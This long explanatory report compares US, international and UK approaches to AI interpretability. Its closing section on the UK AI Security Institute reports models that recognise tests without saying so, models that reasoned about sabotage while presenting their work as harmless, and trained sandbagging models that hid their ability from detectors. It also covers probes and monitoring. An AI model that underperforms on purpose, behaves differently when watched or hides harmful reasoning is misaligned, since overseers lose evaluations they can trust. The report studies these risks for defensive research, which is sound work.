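**Agentic AI interpretability for auditable autonomy.** An agent repeatedly sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, so its operators need to know why it took a whole series of actions. Knowing why the model produced one particular word helps them little. DARPA wants tools that can reconstruct an agent's internal state and show how far ahead it is planning. It also wants the tools to propose testable explanations when a monitor detects that the agent has departed from its instructions.

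One suggestion is to collect behavioural "fingerprints", meaning patterns that identify common kinds of failure or link them to a particular part of the training process. This overlaps with the work on long-horizon failures. The main difference is that researchers here may use the agent's internals as well as its behaviour.

**Evaluation of AI systems for scientific discovery.** AI systems are beginning to exceed human experts in some scientific fields, which makes it hard for those experts to judge the systems' work. People can check code and proofs directly, but causal explanations and judgments about which experiment to run are much harder to assess and may take years to confirm. DARPA wants better ways to combine expert opinion with automated judges, and tests of whether those judges are reliable. The product would be a package of evidence that identifies errors in the AI's work and is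 good enough for other scientists to build on.

This challenge fits least well under interpretability, because a chemist can confirm that a new catalyst works without knowing how the AI came up with it. The challenge qualifies only because DARPA's definition includes making the "impacts" of AI systems understandable. An award for it would still count as interpretability research in any tally of AI Forge's projects, even if nobody on the team studied why a model behaves as it does.

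### From call to award

DARPA's request for information in June drew nearly 130 responses from universities, which DARPA took as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. The responses are weaker evidence than that, because responding committed a university to nothing and could lead to funding and access to large-scale computing. Universities also had to rank the three strands by interest, and DARPA's total does not separate out those that ranked interpretability first.

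The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the programme's forum. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website, describes how awards are made. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the members and passes their submissions to the AI Forge Governing Council. The Council invites some teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The teams have 12 months to do the work and then demonstrate their results to the Council.

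By August 2026 the site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. In October DARPA's programme page still listed no winners. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, and further calls should follow about every six months.

Each university may submit only one short proposal per round, on one challenge from one strand. This keeps the number of proposals manageable, but a university with strong groups in both interpretability and security has to choose between them. Interpretability therefore competes with the programme's other two subjects before the Council sees any proposals. DARPA's rules do not reserve a share of the awards for interpretability, so the number of interpretability projects could be small.

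In the first round, teams work through the cloud, and their proposals estimate the computing power or "model credits" they will need. Credits for a commercial model normally only let a team send it questions and receive answers. For white-box research, which examines a model's internals, a team would need a company to grant it deeper access or a model whose weights are public.

AI Forge is more of a defence programme than XAI, whose measures of success were mostly civilian. GovSignals names thirteen government sponsors, and all except NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence bodies, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA. The benchmarks are supposed to reflect missions, and government agencies will watch to see whether the results are useful to them.

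### Two lists of critical technologies

The US government also keeps an official list of technologies that matter to national security. OSTP issued one version in February 2024, under President Biden, and the University of Missouri System's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List* reproduces it. The Trump administration replaced that version in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August. Congress requires such a strategy after each new National Security Strategy.

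| | February 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology areas | 18 | 14 |
| Heading for AI | Artificial intelligence | Artificial intelligence and autonomy |
| Subfields of AI | 10 | 12 |
| Entries closest to interpretability | "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use"; "AI assurance and assessment techniques" | "Interpretability and control"; "Adversarial robustness and AI security" |
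| Role of the subfields | To describe the scope of each area in more detail | To illustrate the scope of each area, without being comprehensive |

The older list does not mention interpretability by name. It would have come under safety and trust, or perhaps under assurance, which means gathering evidence that a system works as it should. The 2026 list names interpretability and drops the words "safety", "trust" and "responsible use" from the AI entries. Its wording also closely follows the Action Plan, since interpretability, control and robustness are the three subjects the White House had assigned to DARPA a year earlier.

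The 2024 list was also a national security list, and officials under Biden already treated safer and more trustworthy AI as important for security. The new entry therefore doesn't move interpretability from safety to national security, but it does change how officials describe the work. In the earlier entry, they named the qualities they wanted AI to have and left the methods open, whereas they now name two fields of research without specifying whom that research should protect.

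The heading interpretability now appears under may matter as much as its addition to the list. In 2024, the list put autonomous vehicles and autonomous command and control under a separate heading from AI. They now share a heading with interpretability, and the strategy makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, along with undersea warfare and space. A reader who first saw interpretability on this list would probably assume it was for controlling autonomous weapons and vehicles.

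Words missing from the list are weaker evidence because the White House calls the subfields illustrative, so the absence of "safety" does not mean that officials have rejected safety research. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* made the same point about models whose weights anyone can download. The list also omits these models, even though the Action Plan had called them essential for academic research. OSTP and the National Security Council have promised more detailed plans for each technology, and the AI plan should clarify what officials mean to include.

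The list is also a poor guide to budgets, because a place on it comes with no money. The White House tells agencies to maintain American leadership in the broad areas, such as AI and autonomy, but gives no separate instruction about the subfields, so an agency could comply by spending everything on robotics. Only a month before the list came out, the White House had dropped interpretability from its research priorities for fiscal year 2028.

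### The case for the national security classification

A military programme has identifiable users. AI Forge starts with the people who have to certify an AI system, decide whether to follow its advice or find out why it failed. Researchers can ask them what they need to know and later test whether a method provided it, for example by checking whether a convoy officer overrides an AI agent when she should. Much other interpretability research starts with a model and what can be learned about it, and it is often unclear who needs the findings.

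The stakes in defence are also high enough to justify expensive methods, because a mistake could kill people. A military deciding whether to let an AI system act without human approval has far more reason to pay for them than a company that uses AI to recommend films, which will not pay for a causal analysis of each recommendation. New technologies often start out expensive and get cheaper with use. If interpretability follows this pattern, defence is a plausible first customer.

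Supporters can also argue that the market underfunds this research. In its 2026 strategy, the White House tells agencies to bear more of the cost of security research where private investors have "less incentive" to pay for it. DARPA makes the same claim about the challenges in AI Forge. The claim is only partly convincing for interpretability in general, because several of the leading AI companies have interpretability teams and publish their findings. It is much more convincing for problems specific to government, such as explaining a system that works with old military equipment, or tracing a failure in a commercial model without the vendor's help. Few companies would pay for research that helps customers blame the company's own product for a failure.

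National security may also be the easiest classification to fund. The Action Plan is otherwise hostile to regulation, and it calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. Yet it gives interpretability its own section and justifies it on strategic grounds. Researchers who care mainly about safety could reasonably accept the military reason if it pays for work they wanted to do anyway.

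### Objections and replies

The access rules are the most obvious drawback. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can work on one, even as technical lead, but each needs approval before taking part in the pitch. Permanent residents must file the same paperwork, which includes a written justification and two identity documents. University research groups in AI often depend on foreign students, so the rules could slow a team down or affect whom it recruits. CSET noted that many of those who advised the White House on the Action Plan, including Google, had stressed that immigration was important for American AI, but that the plan did not mention immigration.

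The programme restricts who can take part much more than who can use the results. GovSignals describes the work as fundamental research and encourages teams to release it under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. A laboratory in Toronto could not win an award, but it could download the tools a year later. This is a good defence of the programme as far as software is concerned, but the laboratory would still lack access to the companies' models and would have had no say in the choice of problems.

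That choice is the basis for a second objection, that AI Forge neglects harms to civilians. DARPA wants to help operators, auditors and the officials who certify systems, not rejected loan applicants, patients or job applicants.

DARPA expects its results to "ultimately benefit the entire field", and some of them probably will. The same causal test works on both the convoy planner and the bank's network. XAI's results were also easy to reuse outside defence, but AI Forge's benchmarks are meant to be closer to military missions. A benchmark for trained officers will not measure whether a loan applicant could understand an explanation or use it to challenge the decision. This seems a better reason to fund civilian research alongside AI Forge than to change AI Forge. The gap matters more if officials treat the defence programme as the government's whole effort.

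A sponsor who wants to use AI may also prefer reassuring answers. DARPA's working hypothesis is that research in the three strands "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies", but a tool that reveals a serious flaw in a model will at least delay its adoption. DARPA has partly anticipated this. It warns against over-trust and wants decision-makers to have "justified confidence", so a team that showed a popular system to be unfit for use should count as a success. Whether it does will depend largely on whether the Governing Council agrees when it sees the demonstration.

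The companies have an interest in the outcome as well. Eight of them helped to choose the challenges, and DARPA tells companies that the programme will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Government officials may use the tools to inspect those same systems. Leaving the companies out would be hard, since they own the models and know the most about them. The black-box challenge offers some protection, because methods that need only a system's behaviour do not depend on the developer's goodwill.

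The timetable may be the most practical problem. DARPA describes the aim of its first interpretability challenge as "a broadly applicable causal science of model behavior", but a project lasts 12 months and requires only a fifth of the lead researcher's time. A team could produce a useful tool or a convincing experiment in a year, and it can propose further work in later rounds. But a new science usually needs researchers who can work on a question for longer, and a team that spends its first months arranging access to a company's model will have even less time for research.

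## Interpretability as a feature of trustworthy AI

NIST, the US standards agency, takes a broader view of interpretability than DARPA does in AI Forge. Its guidance is for anyone who builds, buys or uses AI, and it treats understandability as one of several qualities of a good product. For example, a bank choosing software to screen loan applications also wants the software to be accurate, secure and fair, and to protect applicants' privacy, and it may accept a little less of one quality to get more of another. NIST advises organisations on how to weigh these qualities, but following the advice is voluntary.

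### Four principles for an explanation

NIST researchers proposed a standard for explanations in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or for the process behind them.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
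- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principles cover only systems that should be explainable, either because their developers want them to be or because a law requires it. Some AI systems may not need explanations.

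The first principle deliberately sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The requirements that an explanation be meaningful and accurate set that standard, but they can conflict. A full account of a network's calculations would confuse most people, and a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues let the level of detail vary with the audience, much as a neuroscience professor describes a new finding in detail to a colleague and more simply to an undergraduate.

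Explanation accuracy is much the same as faithfulness. It differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer was right. A bank could correctly refuse a borrower who would have defaulted and still give her a false reason. In 2021, engineers had standard measures of decision accuracy, but researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Even so, NIST had named explanation accuracy as a requirement, and DARPA's measures for its XAI programme did not include it.

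Knowledge limits are about when a system should decline to answer. For example, if a program that identifies birds gets a picture of an apple, it should reply that it cannot find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should say so instead of guessing the species.

### A refused loan

The bank's letter to its rejected applicant, which blames her debts, meets the first principle simply by giving a reason.

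The explanation is probably meaningful to her as well, though she might prefer to know what she could change. The bank would have to write different explanations for other people. Its developers may want technical detail to find faults, while a regulator wants to know whether the bank is obeying the law.

Accuracy is harder. Suppose the network gives each applicant a score and the bank lends to anyone with at least 600. This applicant scores 570. Her postcode lowers her score by 60 points, and every $1,000 of debt lowers it by 6. The bank could truthfully write that it would have approved the loan if she had owed $5,000 less, which would have added 30 points. But it would also have approved the loan if she had lived in a postcode with no penalty, which would have raised her score to 630.

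The bank's statement about the $5,000 is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Phillips and colleagues cite researchers who consider such explanations sufficient, and note that they can protect a company's intellectual property because they need not reveal how the model works. In this case, the bank's letter is true, but the applicant would never suspect from it that her postcode mattered, so she wouldn't know to ask the bank about it.

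The detail the bank left out was enough to change the decision, so omitting it seems to go beyond the simplification that NIST's principle allows. It may also be the detail that matters most legally, if the postcode is a proxy for race. The Federal Reserve gave a similar warning about rent and employment records in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

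As for knowledge limits, the applicant might be self-employed and paid from abroad, while nearly all the network's training examples were people with local salaries. The system should detect this mismatch and pass her application to a member of staff. It should do the same if its estimate is too uncertain. But the bank sets the limit on uncertainty, and a bank that wanted to save on staff could set it so high that the system almost never referred anyone.

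Explanations also carry risks for the bank. One letter reveals little about the network, but a competitor who submitted hundreds of applications with slightly different debts could work out that each $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 6 points. Phillips and colleagues raise this problem but don't estimate how many explanations a competitor would need.

According to the 2021 report, no known system could discuss its decision with a person, answering follow-up questions and asking its own. Chatbots can now do this, which should make explanations more meaningful but does not make them more accurate.

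### One characteristic among seven

In January 2023, NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI that Congress had told it to produce. NIST reports developing the framework over 18 months with more than 240 organisations. The framework's second part divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", organisations should explain, validate and document their models and interpret the outputs in context.

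The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

NIST singles out two of these. It treats validity and reliability as the foundation, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all the others. It does not single out explainability and interpretability, and expects their importance to vary from one use to another.

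The characteristics can also conflict. NIST mentions a trade-off between interpretability and privacy, which could arise if the bank explained a refusal by showing the applicant a similar person who got a loan. It also says organisations "might face a tradeoff between predictive accuracy and interpretability". This is more cautious than DARPA's claim of an "inherent tension" between the two, and is compatible with Cynthia Rudin's view that an interpretable model is often just as accurate.

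NIST leaves organisations to settle these trade-offs themselves. It says the answer depends on the values at stake, and asks them to decide openly and be able to justify the result. This is reasonable for a guide that has to cover both hospitals and spam filters, but it also makes the guide hard to violate. NIST calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable, yet a bank could choose one for a small gain in accuracy without breaking any rule NIST has set.

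### What happened, how and why

According to NIST, transparency can show "what happened" in a system, explainability can show "how" it made a decision, and interpretability can show "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a neural network gave the applicant a score of 570. Transparency would mean releasing records of what data the network received, when it received them, and what score it returned. Explainability would mean describing how the network turns debts and postcodes into points. Interpretability would let a loan officer understand that 570 means the network predicts too high a risk of default, not that it has detected possible fraud.

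Researchers use the terms differently from NIST, and mechanistic interpretability is closer to what NIST calls explainability. The line between "how" and "why" is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because knowing that the applicant's postcode lowered their score by 60 points helps answer both. The distinction is most useful as a reminder that an engineer's account of the mechanism may not help a loan officer understand the result.

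NIST recommends that organisations manage a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms that suit the reader, and a lack of interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. The chapter gives no method for checking that these descriptions are correct, but refers readers to the four principles, which include a requirement for accuracy. An organisation that reads only the 2023 text could easily miss that requirement.

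### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The wording on explainability has not changed so far. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked for cuts to NIST's guidance. Those cuts could affect the passage on fairness, which discusses equity and systemic bias, but they give NIST no reason to drop explainability. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, version 1.0 is under revision, and the 2023 text remains available.

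NIST has extended the framework with profiles that adapt it to a technology or sector. It issued one for generative AI in July 2024. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will recommend specific practices to operators of critical infrastructure.

The official vocabulary has changed more than the advice. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By the next day, NIST had retitled its web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

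### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and last revised them in May 2024. Principle 1.3 covers transparency and explainability. Under the current text (OECD, 2024), those who develop or run AI should provide plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", so that the people affected can understand it. Under a separate clause, they should provide information that lets people challenge an output that harms them.

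An independent expert group that the European Commission set up in June 2018 wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, as the group's coordinator recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). The group published the guidelines in April 2019. One of their four ethical principles is "explicability", which calls for openness about what a system is for and can do and, as far as possible, for explaining its decisions to the people affected. The group argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

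The two texts differ most over systems that nobody can explain. Under the OECD principle, a bank could argue that a plain account of its network's logic was not feasible, though it would still have to give the applicant some information to help challenge the refusal. If a model is a black box, the EU group wants other safeguards, such as records that let others trace and audit the system, and more of them where a mistake would do more harm. This is useful because an auditor with the bank's records might discover the effect of the postcode even if the bank could not explain its own network.

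In its account of the 2024 update, the OECD says it avoided the word "ethics" and preferred specific terms such as "explainability" because ethics depend on values that differ between cultures. But specific terms have not produced uniform rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, a comparison of AI rules around the world, found that governments with the same concerns about transparency had chosen different requirements.

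Both texts are voluntary, although the EU later imposed binding duties through the AI Act.

### The Pentagon's word is "traceable"

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For its AI to be traceable, the department must develop and use it so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology". The department also wants auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

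Good records could meet much of this requirement. They could show the officer using the convoy planner where its maps came from and who had tested it, but they might not show why it chose the northern road. NIST would probably class most of this as transparency. When the department adopted the principle, researchers in DARPA's XAI programme were still working on the harder problem of explaining individual outputs so that users would trust a system appropriately.

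The department uses the vocabulary of trustworthy products for a military purpose. It applies the principle to its own systems, for the benefit of its own staff. People outside the department cannot use the principle to challenge a decision, although enabling such challenges is the main reason for explanations in the EU guidelines.

### Why make it voluntary?

NIST designed its framework for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI. A hospital and a bank can therefore both use it and decide for themselves how much explanation each system needs, without waiting for a legislature to define what counts as an explanation. NIST can also update its advice when the technology changes, as it did for generative AI.

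Shared terms are useful even where governments impose no binding duties. A bank that buys its loan software can ask every supplier how it tests explanation accuracy and write the answer into the contract, making it binding on the supplier.

A general duty to explain could do harm while interpretability methods are immature. A company that had to explain every output, but had no reliable way of doing so, would be tempted to make up a plausible explanation. NIST's approach lets the company admit that it does not know why its system produced an output. This argument works best for low-stakes uses. When the stakes are high, a bank that could not explain its model's outputs could also choose a simpler model or leave the decision to a person.

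### Vague terms and no penalty

This flexibility makes the principles less precise. NIST does not define how many applicants must understand an explanation before it counts as meaningful, or how confident a system must be before it gives an answer. Two banks could treat applicants quite differently and both say they follow the principles. The term "trustworthy" is also disputed. AlgorithmWatch criticized the EU expert group's draft in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

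NIST cannot penalise anyone who ignores its advice, so any consequences have to come from elsewhere. For a national bank, they might come from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses of AI. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC (2026) grouped its advice under sixteen headings, which include documentation and transparency but not explainability. It wrote the framework mainly for generative AI and agents, so a conventional credit-scoring model would come under separate guidance.

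Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC had not addressed the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI.

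In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of reasons, whether or not the lender follows the NIST framework. Lending is therefore a poor test of the voluntary approach, since a bank that explains a rejection may be responding more to the statute than to the framework. The framework matters more for products that no such law covers.

### Do organisations produce explanations?

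Nobody seems to have counted how many users of NIST's framework explain their systems' outputs. NIST publishes examples of how organisations use the framework, but these come from organisations willing to describe their work. McKinsey's 2024 survey on the state of AI gives a rough idea of companies in general. In it, 40% of respondents saw explainability as a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. This suggests that many companies recognise the problem without acting on it, though some may have had more urgent risks to deal with.

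Even a full count of explanations would not show how many were accurate. The bank could send a clear letter to every rejected applicant and never mention postcodes. To find out, an auditor would have to rerun a sample of refusals with different postcodes and compare the results with the reasons in the letters. The audits that Better Markets proposes could include such a test, but NIST's framework does not oblige a bank to allow it.

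## Interpretability as safety research in the United Kingdom

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, study the insides of models in large part because a modern language model may behave differently when it is being tested. It can detect signs that a request comes from a tester and change its response, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. The bank's network, by contrast, treats test applications exactly like real ones, so rerunning loan applications with different postcodes is a fair test of it.

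### Why tests of behaviour may not be enough

Developers train models by rewarding good outputs until such outputs become common, but many different internal processes could produce them. A model that avoids a harmful action only when there are signs that someone is checking would pass the same tests as one that avoids it in every situation. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* describes the team's subject as AI systems that pursue a seriously harmful course of action on their own, outside human control. The institute's researchers think no known technical safeguard will stay reliable once AI surpasses general human ability.

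*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AISI that show how misleading the outputs of two Anthropic models can be. When AISI asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone relying on those unprompted remarks would have thought that the newer model noticed tests about a fifth as often, although it recognised them more than three times as often when asked.

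This does not prove that Opus 4.6 silently recognised the tests while it worked, because AISI's question may have prompted it to consider the possibility. To find out, researchers would need evidence from inside the model during the task. AISI hopes interpretability can supply that evidence, but it cannot yet do so dependably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to flag the tests it recognised, and none of the interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict the flags.

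Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for now reading this text takes fewer resources than examining the models' internals. In April 2026, AISI used it to catch models that reasoned about sabotage while presenting their work as harmless. The case for examining internals gets stronger if developers build models that reason without writing anything down, or if the written reasoning stops matching what the models do.

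### A tool for other research

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, has no separate chapter on interpretability. Its chapters on risks cover subjects such as cyber attacks, crime and autonomous systems. Its chapters on solutions cover alignment (building models that do not try to do harm), control (stopping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and safeguards against misuse.

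Interpretability methods appear in these chapters. In the chapter on autonomous systems, AISI proposes probing a model's hidden states for signs of deception, and calls it "essential" to compare such white-box methods with black-box ones. In the control chapter, it lists probes among several things that future monitoring might include. In the alignment chapter, it describes a narrow problem for white-box researchers to solve, so that their work can be useful "without requiring full neural network decompilation", which means translating the whole network into something like readable code.

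Two months earlier, interpretability was more prominent in AISI's plans. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists "interpretability for worst-case guarantees" as one of three problems that alignment methods must together solve. Suppose a model writes software for a government department, and its developers have good evidence that it makes a harmful mistake in no more than one task in 10,000. The department can probably find and repair the mistakes if they are scattered at random, but it is in much more danger if they all fall on the few tasks that change its security settings. AISI wants a way to rule out the second pattern, which an average error rate cannot do because it is the same in both cases.

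AISI's staffing also suggests that it treats interpretability as a means to an end. In 2025 it had a team named after a type of method, White Box Control. By December the same work belonged to a Model Transparency team, named for the goal of letting people see what a model is doing. According to AISI's mid-2026 recruitment advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the team's job is to keep tests and monitoring reliable as models become harder to see into. One possible project is to use white-box methods to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. But AISI wants black-box methods too, and it lists interpretability experience as useful but not required for applicants.

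In May 2026 the team published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. AISI lists it on its blog under "Model Transparency"; the blog has no category for interpretability. But the team also builds general tools. Sid Black, one of its researchers, released software for running probes and similar methods on large models. In his tests on a single graphics chip, it ran 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives.

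### From "Safety" to "Security"

The AI Security Institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the technology trade association techUK, describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security.

The change is clearest in the work on crime. The 2025 agenda has a chapter on criminal misuse, which describes how AISI works with the Home Office and law enforcement to study possible crimes, and it mentions early work on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The agenda also prominently features partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

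The institute remained concerned about losing control of AI after it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In August 2024, before the change, it was planning structured arguments for the safety of future models, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. Three chapters of its 2025 agenda cover the same concerns. The new name also left room for interpretability. AISI published all its posts about white-box research after the change, starting in July 2025.

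In the United States, interpretability work labelled as national security is different from AISI's. AI Forge's interpretability tools are meant to help officers tell when to rely on a system, while AISI's are meant to show when a model is concealing something. "Security" in the institute's name mainly means protecting the public from AI that criminals misuse or that acts on its own, and most of this could equally be called "safety".

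### A game of hidden ability

AISI's best-documented white-box work concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. If a model could hide its skill at hacking, for example, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a 2025 progress report, gives this risk as the reason for starting the work.

The researchers' early results were discouraging. They first tested white-box and black-box methods on models they had told to underperform, and were surprised by how much worse both performed with a larger model and a harder task. Probes also did worse, though unevenly, on models the researchers had trained to underperform.

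In December 2025 AISI published a larger study, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One internal team trained five models for each game. Some sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless a particular condition held, while the rest performed at full ability. Any model could also have a harmless quirk, such as switching languages. The other team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It tried ten methods of three kinds.

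Black-box methods mostly failed. The detecting team read records of the models' behavior and prompted them to admit to sandbagging, but the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones closely enough to show no obvious signs of it.

White-box methods did better. One type of probe was trained to separate true statements from false ones, and another was trained on examples of models following an instruction to underperform. Both were somewhat useful in the first stage, but the harmless quirks later caused false positives, and the team lost confidence in the probes.

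The third approach was to train a suspect model further on correct solutions to tasks it seemed unable to do. A single example from the test itself restored full performance every time. But the same training also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

The study supports AISI's view that a model's internals can contain evidence that its behaviour does not. It supports interpretability less strongly, because the most effective remedy required access to the model but no understanding of it. AISI still wants to detect sandbagging, because a model that hides its ability may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that models trained to fail on cue may poorly represent real sandbagging. A model that sandbagged by its own reasoning would have to work out when to do it, which might make it easier to catch.

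The Model Transparency team has also examined steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress the signs that it has recognised a test, its earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on that recognition. Anthropic had used this technique on its own models, and AISI's team tried it on GLM-5, a Chinese model whose weights are public. According to a summary by gentic.news, stronger steering did not consistently produce larger effects, and the team advised caution about safety claims based on steering.

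The toy network that packs three concepts into two neurons suggests one reason for this. To suppress the first concept, a researcher would subtract some of its direction, (1, 0), from the two neurons' activations. This would also strengthen the other two concepts, because their directions, (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), partly point the opposite way. A change in behaviour might then have nothing to do with the concept the researcher meant to suppress.

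### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched on July 30, 2025. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the two problems the project funds work on. Control means preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. Alignment means designing systems that do not attempt such actions. Interpretability is one of several disciplines that might help with these problems.

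Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding in its AI Action Plan. The two governments were therefore asking for some of the same research, though for different reasons.

British ministers have also described the purpose in other ways. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government's launch announcement, technology secretary Peter Kyle connected the institute's alignment work with "safeguarding our national security". Seven months later, in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan presented alignment research as a way to build trust and so speed up AI adoption. The fund's two research questions fit AISI's account best, because both are about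 preventing dangerous actions. A project that increased public trust without making AI safer would not answer either question.

The fund's backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and four companies with a large stake in AI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 they had brought the fund's total to £27 million. Researchers could get up to £1 million each, along with computing power and advice from AISI staff.

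AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It first judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. It then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants. A laboratory in Toronto could apply for these grants, although it could not apply to AI Forge.

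### What AISI wants to know about models' internals

The research areas range from theoretical subjects, such as computational complexity and game theory, to more experimental ones. Interpretability has its own page here, AISI's *Interpretability*, which divides the questions into four groups.

**Lie detection.** AISI asks whether researchers can tell when a model is lying, and whether a detector that works on today's models will work on later ones. This is difficult partly because it can be unclear what a probe is detecting. If a user tells a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a probe that activates might be tracking the model's own belief, the user's belief, or the model's willingness to go along with the error. Only the last has much to do with deception. AISI also asks whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", which any advanced system would have to use to deceive. A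 detector for such mechanisms would be far more trustworthy than one that had merely worked so far. Another possibility is to question a model while monitoring its hidden states, as a polygraph examiner monitors a person's physical responses.

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Ideally each item stands for one concept, separating concepts that are packed together in each neuron. AISI wants more efficient ways to do this and fixes for known faults, such as "holes" in what an item detects. For example, an item that seems to detect cities might not activate for Paris, because a separate item already covers Paris and the method is designed to use as few items as possible. A monitor that relied on the city item would then miss Paris.

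More capable models may also use concepts that people do not have. AISI suggests that researchers practise on systems that already outperform people in a narrow field, such as chess programs, by trying to explain moves that no human would have found.

AISI wants to know whether researchers can make tests more informative by changing a model's hidden states. They might stop the model from recognising a test, bring out a hidden ability, or alter a belief to see how the model would act in a situation that a prompt cannot convincingly imitate. AISI considers no existing technique reliable enough to depend on.

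**Eliciting bad contexts.** A model might behave well in every test but badly in a situation nobody thought to try. AISI asks whether the model's internals contain enough information to identify that situation. If so, developers could include such cases in training. This is the narrow problem from the 2025 agenda, and solving it would be valuable even if researchers still did not understand most of the network.

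AISI's list of questions is much closer to basic research than DARPA's AI Forge challenges are. None of the questions mentions a specific user or a deadline, and a mathematician could work on some of them without using a commercial model. But AISI is interested in a model's knowledge of chess, for example, only as a means to making AI safer, and it explains how answering each group of questions would help.

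### Grants and the missing second round

When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it described three projects to illustrate their range, none of them mainly about examining the internals of an existing model. The closest was Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is designing a system whose reasoning people can inspect from the start. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language that an inspector can read.

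This should be more faithful than a post-hoc explanation like the bank's letter, because the checking component acts on the text itself. If the text left out the real reason for a hypothesis, the checker would not have it either. However, the text would show only what the components exchanged, and each component could be as hard to interpret as any other network.

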